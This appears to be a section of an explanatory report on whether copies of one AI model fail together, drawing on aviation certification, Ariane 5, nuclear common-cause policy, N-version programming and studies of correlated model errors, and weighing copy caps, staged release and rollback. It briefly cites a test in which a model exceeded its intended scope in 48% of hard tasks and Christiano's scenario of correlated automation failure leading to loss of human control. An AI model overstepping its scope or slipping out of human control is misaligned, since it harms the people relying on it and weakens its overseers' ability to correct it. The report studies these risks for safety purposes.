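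"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure to happen during the working life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how manufacturers can comply, puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure goes back to Concorde in the 1960s, when British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. They therefore wanted such failures to cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided this limit equally among them, which allowed each one in a billion.

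The ban on single failures does not depend on that figure. Designers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any knowledgeable person would agree could not happen, but manufacturers may not use a probability calculation to justify an exception. The FAA also treats several failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If one programming error could crash two flight computers, losing both counts as one failure.

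Under this definition, all the copies of an AI model would normally count as one part, because nobody can show that copies with the same weights fail independently. If a fault in the model could kill two people, the rule would forbid the model's release, however unlikely the fault, unless something else contained it. The FAA adds that no common cause may disable both a part and the safeguard that contains its failure, so a second copy of the model would not qualify as a safeguard for the first. If a model recommended insulin doses, simple, separate software in the pump that enforced a maximum dose might qualify.

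The FAA requires more than a calculation because calculations of probabilities as small as one in a billion are uncertain. A design that meets that figure still does not comply if experience suggests that the failure can happen. Nobody can observe such a small chance directly, but an inspector can check whether two computers share a power supply.

For some equipment, the FAA limits the effect of a failure without estimating its probability. For example, it requires that a single failure in the brakes no more than double the distance an aircraft needs to stop. The circumstances of brake failures vary too much for anyone to calculate their outcome or frequency, but the FAA considers this limit safe enough. A regulator could similarly limit how many people one fault in an AI model can affect.

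Applying the airliner rule to AI requires deciding whether an aircraft corresponds to one copy or to the whole fleet. Suppose each failure kills one person. If each copy counts as an aircraft, its chance of failure is about one in 24 million per hour in both the independent and all-or-none models. That meets the FAA's limit of about one in ten million for failures that kill only a few people. If the whole fleet counts as one aircraft, the disaster in the all-or-none model is about 40 times too frequent and also results from a single failure. The independent model fails on that basis too, because someone dies on most days. An aircraft's size limits how many of its passengers one fault can kill, but a fleet of AI copies has no such limit unless someone sets one.

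### Ariane 5's identical backup

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. It had two guidance units to measure its orientation and movement, one in use and the other running as a backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the units had identical hardware and software, and both shut down at almost the same moment.

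Each unit had tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format too small to hold it. The same code had worked on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to save computing capacity, believing that their values could not get too large. Ariane 5 did not need the calculation after lift-off, but it kept running because this had made it easier to restart an interrupted countdown on Ariane 4.

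The inquiry board traced the shutdown to an engineering culture that prepared only for random hardware faults. If a chip breaks, it makes sense to turn off that unit and switch to the backup. Here the fault was in the software, so this response turned off two healthy units. The board recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best accepted methods show it is correct. It also wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimates instead of stopping.

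A second copy of a model kept as a backup has the same weakness. It helps if a server breaks, but not if both copies misread the same document. A good record also offers limited reassurance once conditions change. The guidance software had worked on every Ariane 4 flight that used it, but nobody had tested the units on a simulated Ariane 5 flight path. The board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

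### The beta-factor model

Engineers can estimate how much a backup is worth with the beta-factor model, one of the oldest models of common-cause failure. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. Let Q be the chance that one channel of a safety system fails, and let β be the fraction of its failures that hit every channel at once. As Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method for the Analysis*, explain, the chance of a shared failure is βQ and the chance that a channel fails by itself is (1−β)Q. Two channels therefore both fail with probability:

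P(both fail) = βQ + [(1−β)Q]²

Suppose each of two channels fails with probability 0.001 and 10% of failures are shared. The chance that both fail is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 0.0001. An engineer who assumed independence would calculate 0.000001, which is 100 times too low.

| Number of channels | Chance that all fail, if independent | If 10% of failures are shared | If all failures are shared |
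|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in 1,000 | one in 1,000 | one in 1,000 |
| 2 | one in a million | about one in 9,900 | one in 1,000 |
| 3 | one in a billion | about one in 10,000 | one in 1,000 |

Adding a third channel makes a system 1,000 times safer if its channels fail independently, but barely helps once a tenth of failures are shared (β = 0.1). Cutting β to 0.01 would make the two-channel system about nine times safer, so making the channels less alike is usually better than adding more. When failures are rare, β is almost equal to the failure correlation ρ.

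Engineers often have too little data to measure β. One method for hardware scores a system on eight features, including diversity, testing and safety culture, and converts the total into a β between 0.001 and 0.3. Shorthill and colleagues adapted it for software and raised the upper limit to 0.999, because channels that run the same program share its defects. They also replaced the score for physical separation with one for how similar the channels' inputs are. A software defect causes a failure only under particular conditions, so identical programs may not fail together if they receive different inputs. For copies of an AI model, β would likewise depend on both their weights and what people use them for.

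These scores rely on expert judgement, so the beta-factor model still requires some guesswork. It also assumes that a shared fault affects every channel, whereas a fault in an AI model might affect only the 10,000 copies that handle a certain kind of form. Shorthill and colleagues deal with this by putting a component into several groups, each with its own β.

### Shared software in nuclear plants

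Nuclear plants have several redundant sets of safety equipment, but one programming error could disable all of them if identical digital systems control them. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* (2022), U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff wrote that there was too little experience to estimate this risk reliably. For the equipment that matters most to safety, they would therefore not approve a case that relied on the claim that better design had made shared software failures less likely. Plant owners could instead assume a deliberately high probability of such failures and show that the added risk to the plant would still be small.

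Under the NRC's 1993 policy, if a shared failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different kind of backup that was unlikely to fail from the same cause. The commission that runs the agency published a decision on a more flexible policy in May 2023. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* requires applicants to analyse each possible shared failure and show that they can prevent it or limit its effects, or that it adds little risk. If they cannot, they must provide a different kind of backup, which can be automatic or manual as long as it works in time. The control room must also have independent displays and manual controls for critical safety functions, unless the applicant proposes another approach and the plant is just as safe.

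The change accommodates an objection to requiring diversity everywhere. A second, different control system makes a plant more complex, adds maintenance costs, and can divert staff from work that matters more for safety. But an applicant who cannot show that a shared failure is tolerable still has to provide the backup.

Under a similar rule for AI, a hospital that uses a model to monitor patients might have to show how it would cope if every copy failed. Manual backups would be harder to maintain than in a nuclear plant, which always has trained operators in its control room. A business that has replaced its staff with AI agents may have nobody left who can do the work.

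### Low-stakes decisions and many copies

*Learning with catastrophes* (2016), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, draws a similar distinction in machine learning theory, between ordinary mistakes and events so bad that nobody is willing to let them happen even once. A model normally improves by learning from its mistakes, which does not help if the first mistake is intolerable. Christiano discusses using a "red team" to look for situations in which the model would behave catastrophically, but does not expect this to be enough by itself.

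In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano considers the opposite case, in which no small number of decisions matters much. If a model starts behaving badly, its developers can collect new data and retrain it before the harm becomes serious, so only its average behaviour over a long period matters. Christiano uses this case to study how to choose a good training objective separately from how to make a model pursue that objective reliably in every situation.

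Copying can turn low-stakes decisions into a high-stakes deployment. One wrong prescription is a limited harm, but a million copies could make the same error before anyone notices. If each copy harms people at a steady rate, the total before correction is:

Harm = copies exposed × harm rate per copy × time until correction

Judging a model by its average harm is therefore most reasonable when this total stays small. Limiting how far a fault can reach keeps the total small by reducing how many copies are exposed or how long the fault goes uncorrected.

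Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes a "correlated automation failure". A shock such as a war or a cyberattack pushes some automated systems into unfamiliar conditions, where they start to fail. Their failures disrupt other systems, until people can no longer recover control. Limiting the number of copies of each model would not be enough to prevent this, because the failures could spread from one model to another.

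### Splitting users among different models

A regulator could cap the number of copies of any one version. The cap would reduce both harm and benefits if nobody replaced the missing copies, but total use could stay the same if other models took over the work.

Suppose N users are split equally among k models. Each model has a probability p of failing on a given day, in which case it harms all N/k of its users, and the models fail independently. The mean and variance of the number harmed in a day are:

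Mean = k × (N/k) × p = Np

Variance = k × (N/k)² × p(1−p) = N²p(1−p)/k

Splitting the users leaves the mean unchanged and divides the variance by k. The next table applies this to the all-or-none model. The last column uses the earlier example in which hospitals can treat only 1,000 patients a day.

| Number of models | People injured when one fails | Chance of any failure in a year | Variance of daily injuries | Expected deaths a year |
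|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.04% | about 1,000,000 | about 180 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.4% | about 100,000 | about 180 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3.6% | about 10,000 | about 170 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31% | about 1,000 | about 18 |

Using ten models instead of one makes the largest likely disaster ten times smaller but ten times more frequent. This barely reduces expected deaths, because 100,000 patients would overwhelm the hospitals almost as completely as a million would. Deaths fall sharply only when each model has so few users that hospitals could treat them all. A regulator worried about overloaded services should therefore base the cap on what those services can handle. Ten models would also far exceed the Dutch industrial limit, by a factor of about 36 billion if every injury were a death, compared with more than 300 billion for a single model.

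The benefit is also smaller if different models tend to fail together. If the correlation between any two models' failures is r, the variance with k models is the single-model variance multiplied by [1 + (k−1)r]/k. When r is 0.3, using ten models reduces the variance to 37% of the single-model value, and adding more models can't reduce it below 30%.

Diversity can also mean using worse models. Suppose the best model would harm 365 people a year if everyone used it, while each of nine alternatives would harm 500. Dividing users equally among the ten would harm about 487 a year on average. Someone who judges models by their average harm would object that this harms about 120 more people a year in order to harm fewer at once. The objection is weaker when a second model is nearly as good, or when a few critical services could use the second model without everyone else switching.

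### Staged release and rollback

Releasing a new version in stages, and widening access only if no problems appear, works well under the unknown-rate model. At full scale, a flawed version would harm about 100 people a day, or about 700 if the developer took a week to trace the failures and withdraw it. A first stage with 1% of the copies would harm about seven people in the same time. The chance that a flawed version would get through a week of that first stage without a failure is only about one in 1,100.

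Staged release reduces both average harm and the worst case, while splitting users among equally good models reduces only the worst case. People who count only expected harm can therefore support staged release, as long as the harm it prevents outweighs the losses from delay.

A staged rollout does almost nothing against the all-or-none model. A week-long first stage has a seven-in-a-million chance of including the day on which every copy fails, and even a year of stages would almost certainly miss it. Similarly, a fault triggered only by a leap day would pass every stage in a non-leap year. The stages offer no protection once everyone has the new version, so only a lasting limit would help, such as a cap on copies or a separate safeguard.

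Rolling users back to an earlier version shortens the time until correction. If the all-or-none model's million failures were spread evenly over a day, a developer who withdrew it within an hour would limit the harm to about 42,000 people. If they all happened in the same minute, rollback would come too late. The earlier version may have the same fault, as Ariane 5 inherited its fault from Ariane 4.

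An emergency switch can fail without anyone noticing until they need it. Under an FAA method for such hidden failures, the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks should not exceed one in 1,000. A switch that fails about once in 10,000 hours would therefore need a check every ten hours. If the disaster it is meant to stop had a one-in-a-million chance of happening per hour, the chance of both together would be about one in a billion per hour.

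### When identical copies are safer

Faults are easier to find and repair when all the copies are identical. A failure in one copy gives developers evidence about all the others, and one repair can fix every copy. If developers deployed different models instead, engineers would have to examine and repair each one separately. A regulator that can fund 1,000 days of testing could spend them all on one model, but only ten days on each of 100 models.

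Learning from failures can reverse the result about splitting users, because splitting leaves the mean harm unchanged only if nobody learns from them. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of the flaw in the unknown-rate example, and investigators recognise the flaw and withdraw the model after ten failures. If a single model has a million copies, the flaw would cause ten failures in about two and a half hours, and the expected harm is 1% of ten people, or 0.1. If 100 models instead have 10,000 copies each, and each model has its own 1% chance of a flaw, then on average one is flawed. That model takes ten days to cause ten failures, and the expected harm is ten people, or 100 times higher.

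A single model with careful monitoring may be safer than many different ones when faults cause a steady series of failures that developers can detect. Using different models limits the damage from a fault that gives no warning and makes every copy of a model fail at once. A regulator deciding how much diversity to require would need to know which kind of fault is more common and how quickly developers respond.

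Identical copies also let developers deliver security fixes quickly, but releasing a fix in stages can delay that protection. Suppose attackers are using a weakness in a model to kill 100 people a day. If the developer sends a fix to another tenth of the copies each morning, about 450 people die before every copy has it. Sending it to every copy at once would prevent those deaths. But a fix can also be faulty, as a CrowdStrike update was. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that this fix would kill 100,000 people on its first day if every copy had it, or 10,000 if only a tenth did. The expected toll is 100 deaths for the immediate release and about 460 for the staged one.

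A developer who counted only expected deaths would send the fix to everyone immediately, but one who was especially averse to catastrophes might release it in stages. With the power formula and γ = 1.2, a single accident that kills 100,000 people counts as a million separate deaths, so the immediate release scores 1,000 and the staged one about 510. An emergency exemption for security fixes would therefore depend on the same judgement about large disasters as the F-N line, and on an estimate of how often fixes go wrong.

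## Do copies of one model fail together?

If copies of a model rarely failed at the same time, capping their number or having insurers charge for shared losses would achieve little. Copies with identical weights can fail differently because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can give different answers to the same question. Most copies are also working on different questions at any moment.

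### Hard inputs and random slips

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the late 1970s, when they hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running every version and taking a majority vote on the output. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why separately written versions generally would not fail independently.

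Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on input x. If two programmers work without contact and their versions both receive x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean would be the chance of a joint failure if the versions failed independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

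Small differences in difficulty between inputs can remove much of the benefit of voting. In one example, the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and 10% of programmers get the hardest inputs wrong. An engineer who assumed that versions fail independently would expect a vote among five of them to fail less than once in a billion inputs. Reaching that rate actually takes seventeen. On any input that more than half of programmers get wrong, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

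The formula also applies to two copies of a language model if θ(x) is the chance that a fresh copy fails on input x. The next table compares three models that each fail 1% of the time on average.

| Model | Both copies fail, same input | ρ, same input | Both copies fail, unrelated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails on 1% of inputs | 1% | 1 | 0.01% |
| Fails half the time on 2% of inputs | 0.5% | about 0.5 | 0.01% |
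| Fails 1% of the time on every input | 0.01% | 0 | 0.01% |

A standard accuracy test would give all three models the same score, but their results would differ if one copy checked another's work. If the checker missed every error it would have made itself, it would still catch 99% of the failures of the model that fails at random, but none of the failures of the model that always fails on the same inputs. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that an operator who sees several copies agree may mistake a shared error for confirmation.

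The failure correlation across a whole fleet also depends on how often copies receive the same input. If two randomly chosen copies have the same input with probability s, and unrelated inputs otherwise, then:

ρ = s × (variance of θ) / [p(1−p)]

Here p is the mean failure rate. For the model that always fails on the same 1% of inputs, ρ equals s. If s is one in 10,000, a million copies have about 100 times the variance they would have if they failed independently. The same weights can therefore produce a low correlation among copies used by people writing private letters and a high one among copies used by banks that all process the same announcement.

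Developers can also change θ. If they turn the randomness down almost to zero, a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so θ is close to 0 or 1 for every input. A bank might choose this setting to get consistent decisions, but the setting also makes copies repeat each other's errors.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the best-known test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each student worked alone from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, and each program was given a different set so that the tests would not filter out common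 faults.

Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. A blog post, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), calculates that there would have been about 127 joint failures if the programs had failed independently.

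About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always with a computer's limited precision. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot to check for 180 degrees as well. Programmers from both universities made the same mistakes, so a shared teacher can't explain them.

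Advocates of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students, objected that Knight and Leveson had used a casual development process and too few acceptance tests. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults and had never tested whether programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as had happened in their own experiment. They added that a NASA team, which included one of the critics, had since tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and had also rejected the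 hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The reply is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but the NASA result is hard to reconcile with the claim that careless methods caused the correlation.

Voting still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three. They had shown only that engineers who assume programs fail independently will overestimate this benefit. Their programs were small, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and they warned that the result might not extend to other applications.

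Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common fault, made by many agents, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

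Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per program to 131 per group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. But 419 is close to the total number of shared failures, so voting removed the errors that programs made alone but not the ones they shared. Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination of model and language, so they could not compare two attempts by the same model at the same task.

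### Different models with similar errors

Most AI research on correlated errors also compares different models. For models A and B, the extra term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula is a covariance instead of a variance:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance can be negative if different inputs are hard for different models. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions made by different methods and showed that such diversity reduces the chance of several versions failing together.

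The formula also lets us use studies of different models to set a minimum for how much more often copies fail together than chance predicts. The covariance of two variables cannot exceed the average of their variances. So if models A and B fail together more often than chance predicts, the excess among copies of A and the excess among copies of B, given the same inputs, must average at least as much, and could average far more.

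The clearest data on joint failure come from *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues. They examined nine commercial systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others, which recognised speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. Three of the systems processed each of eleven datasets, and on every dataset all three failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the systems' error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%, so with independent errors all three would have failed on 2.7% of recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%. On a set of spoken commands where the systems rarely erred, all three failed on 1% of recordings, more than 200 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

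Shared errors persisted as systems improved. When a system improved between 2020 and 2022, items that both rivals had also got wrong made up 27% of its earlier errors but, on average, only 10% of its corrections. In one case, Amazon's system corrected 78 errors that its rivals shared and introduced 78 new ones.

Some recordings may be so noisy that any system would fail on them. Toups and colleagues did not adjust for this, because an item that is hard for one kind of system can be easy for another. A million copies that mishear the same recording do the same harm whether the fault lies in the weights or in the recording, so the cause makes little difference to a regulator worried about copies. It matters much more to a regulator who wants to split users among several models, because no choice of model helps with an unintelligible recording.

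*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models agreed on 60% of their joint errors, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

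Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong. But it matters for voting, because models that give different wrong answers at least reveal a disagreement.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been poor matches for the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

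*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a September 2026 study of 38 models on ten benchmarks, found that pairs of models that wrote more differently had fewer errors in common, even after accounting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was weak (a rank correlation of −0.22) but had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. To measure how differently two models write, the study compressed their answers to open-ended prompts together and separately, since similar texts compress better together. Because some wrong answers are tempting to many models, it also used the remaining models to estimate how often a pair's wrong answers to the same question would match. Agreement on errors beyond that estimate was about half as large among the most different pairs as among the most similar, but still above chance.

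High correlations can also have innocent explanations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro describes the models as effectively a single oracle with some noise, but the figure overstates what they have in common. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome was the same for all three models. Two sensible forecasters who gave every event a 30% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw.

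Shared training data is one likely cause of common errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, separate errors that come from the data from errors that come from randomness in training. If a dataset contains no qualified applicants from some small group, every model trained on it may reject such applicants, and retraining with fresh randomness won't help. Suppose the group makes up one person in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 people misses the group entirely 37% of the time, and a sample of about 4,600 lowers that chance to 1%. Retraining helps when training on the same data sometimes produces the right answer and sometimes doesn't. Copies of one model share both the data and the outcome of a single training run, so they share both kinds of error.

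### Repeated runs of one model

The evidence closest to the question comes from running the same model many times. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave a fixed model each question at least 30 times, and for two multiple-choice tests they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. They divided its error into bias, the part that persists when many answers are averaged, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of error due to variance.

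This measure has a direct link to the failures of copies. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. If attempts fail a test with probability θ, the expected squared error is θ, of which θ² is bias and θ(1−θ) is variance. Averaged over tests, the share of error due to bias is:

(mean of θ²) / (mean of θ) = P(second copy fails | first copy fails)

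An error-incoherence of 0.9 thus means that a second copy has a 10% chance of failing a test that the first copy failed. (The multiple-choice results use a different formula, so they don't convert exactly.)

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every run. They predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, copies doing long, hard tasks should fail together less often than you would expect from their identical weights.

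Even when a model's errors are mostly random, they can be strongly correlated across copies. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time with an error-incoherence of 0.9. If one copy fails a task, another copy's chance of failing it is 10% instead of 1%, so ρ is about 0.09. If a million copies attempted the same task, the mean number of failures would be 10,000 and the standard deviation about 30,000, compared with about 100 if the failures were independent.

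In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors, but their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent from run to run. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose as models grew, though that trend was noisy. Copies of a larger model might therefore fail less often on routine work but be more likely to make the same error when they do fail.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts these measurements but objects to basing policy on them. Benchmarks have known right answers, but a model in use can drift steadily away from the truth while its answers remain consistent and pass routine checks. Kinne founded a company that sells a way to detect such drift, but the objection is sound, and such drift would affect every copy at once. Hägele and colleagues, who believe their tasks had well-specified goals, also worry that bias would come to dominate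 if developers trained a capable model towards the wrong objective.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) comes closest to measuring the correlation between copies' failures. The researchers gave 224 programming problems to twelve models, and each model wrote five solutions for every combination of five programming languages and three prompts. They dropped solutions that failed three basic checks, ran the rest on the same tests, and counted how often pairs of solutions failed the same tests. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would predict on ordinary tests, and about 72% did on extreme cases such as the largest allowed input.

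Solutions by the same model overlapped more than solutions by different models, and the gap roughly doubled on the extreme cases. The researchers then combined groups of solutions by voting and compared the improvement with what would have been possible if the solutions had failed independently.

| Solutions in each vote | Share of the possible gain, one model | Share of the possible gain, mixed models |
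|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

Copies of one model lost about three-quarters of the benefit they would have gained from failing independently, and mixed models lost more than half. Solutions from different prompts failed on nearly the same tests as solutions from a single prompt, even though one prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and another for an unconventional solution. A company that gives its copies different instructions and expects them to check each other may gain very little.

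Single-model groups were nevertheless the most reliable. With five solutions, their reliability was 94%, compared with 91% for mixed groups. This is probably because strong models had more solutions left after the basic checks and so made up more of the single-model groups.

These figures can't be converted into a ρ for a deployed fleet. Nogueira and colleagues excluded problems that nearly every solution passed or failed, and their overlap score adjusts for how many tests each solution failed. The score therefore leaves out the correlation that arises when every copy fails an entire problem. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also well behind the best available by late 2026.

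### What a direct measurement would need

Evaluators could measure joint failure directly by giving many copies the same tasks and running each task repeatedly. If k runs of a task produce f failures, the best estimate of the chance that two separate runs both fail is f(f−1)/[k(k−1)]. Averaging this over tasks gives an estimate of the mean of θ². Squaring each task's failure rate would overstate it, because the square also pairs each run with itself. For example, with three failures in 30 runs, the correct estimate is 0.7%, while the square is 1%.

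The researchers would also need to vary the context, because deployed copies get the same problem in different conversations, with different instructions and documents. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and two copies both fail 0.6% of the time if they have the same task and context, 0.2% if they have the same task in different contexts, and 0.01% if their tasks are unrelated. The correlations between their failures are then about 0.6, 0.2 and zero. Tests that repeat identical prompts would measure the 0.6, but the correlation would be nearer 0.2 in a hospital network whose doctors describe similar cases in their own words.

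Finally, the test would have to include common shocks, such as a malicious web page that every copy reads, a leap day, the loss of a shared tool or a faulty update. Researchers could run the whole set of tasks with and without each shock and compare the failure rates. None of the studies of AI models in the next table did this.

| Study | What it compared | Repeated runs of one model | Varied contexts |
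|---|---|---|---|
| Toups and colleagues | Commercial systems | No | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Different language models | No | No |
| *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* | Different language models | Five per question, but compared only across models | No |
| Ron and colleagues | Programs by different agents | No | Three programming languages |
| Hägele and colleagues | Runs of one model | At least 30 per question | Different worked examples on two tests |
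| Nogueira and colleagues | Programs by the same and different models | Five per setting | Three prompts, five programming languages |

Measuring correlation without including shocks could miss most of the correlation that matters. Suppose copies working on unrelated tasks fail independently 1% of the time, except on one day in 1,000, when a shock raises every copy's chance of failure to 50%. On ordinary days, the correlation between two copies' failures (ρ) is zero. Over all days it is about 0.023, which makes the variance in the number of failures among a million copies about 23,000 times what it would be if they always failed independently.

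Even a complete laboratory test would leave s unknown, because only records of actual use show how often copies face the same task. Developers hold those records, so a regulator who wanted the failure correlation for a particular deployment would have to require developers either to share the records or to calculate the correlation.

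## Can tests before release measure rare and shared failures?

Before release, a developer has no records of real use and must rely on tests. Tests find common faults quickly, but showing that a rare fault is absent takes far more tests. If a fault affects every copy on the same day, testing more copies that day may add no information.

### The rule of three

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes m independent tests without a failure is (1−p)^m. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Passing all m tests therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

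Evaluators need three million passes to show that a model fails less than once in a million tests. They need three billion to show that it fails less than once in a billion, the FAA's figure for catastrophic failures per flight hour. If each test is a short question that costs one cent, the two sets of tests cost $30,000 and $30 million. If each is an hour of work by an AI agent that costs $10, they cost $30 million and $30 billion.

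A result of zero failures means little unless the number of test cases is known. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model exceeds its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. That is a large improvement, but if the test had 300 cases, the result would still be compatible with a failure rate of 1%. At that rate, a million copies that each met one such task a day would exceed their scope 10,000 times a day.

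The rule also assumes that evaluators notice every failure. If they miss half of them, the limit doubles to 6/m.

### Why engineers could not rely on testing alone

Software engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testing one system until its first failure would take 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 at once would shorten that to 114 years, but one failure would still be too little data for a confident estimate of the failure rate.

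Fixing faults as they appear would take too long to solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used failure data from an experimental program to project how its reliability would improve as programmers removed bugs. The programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli thought that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten of these expensive systems at once. An AI developer can run a million copies of a model, which would cut the expected wait for a failure from 1.1 million years to about 14 months. This answers their objection only if the copies fail independently.

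They also showed that even a long test may not reveal the risk of joint failures. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them should fail together about once in several billion hours. If they actually do so once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of recording no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the system was hundreds of times safer than it is.

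Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a system that has never failed is likely to keep working. For an assessor with no other knowledge of the system, the chance that it survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is:

P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

The system has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion more hours without failure must therefore first watch it run for a billion hours without one. By the same formula, a fleet of AI copies that had gone 30 days without a shared failure would have about an 8% chance of getting through the next year without one.

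Assessors usually know something more, such as how well the developer's earlier products worked. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that after n successes in n attempts, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n+1)/(n+2). Ten safe releases would leave a one-in-12 chance that the eleventh is unsafe. This estimate is probably too low, because it treats each release as a draw from the same population, and a new model may differ from its predecessors in important ways.

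Their data also show diminishing returns from debugging. In tests of a military-style command and control system, engineers needed 12 times as much running time to make the average gap between failures 3.6 times longer. The paper cites a study of several large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A company with one machine could ignore such a fault, but a million copies running continuously would together accumulate 5,000 years of running time in less than two days.

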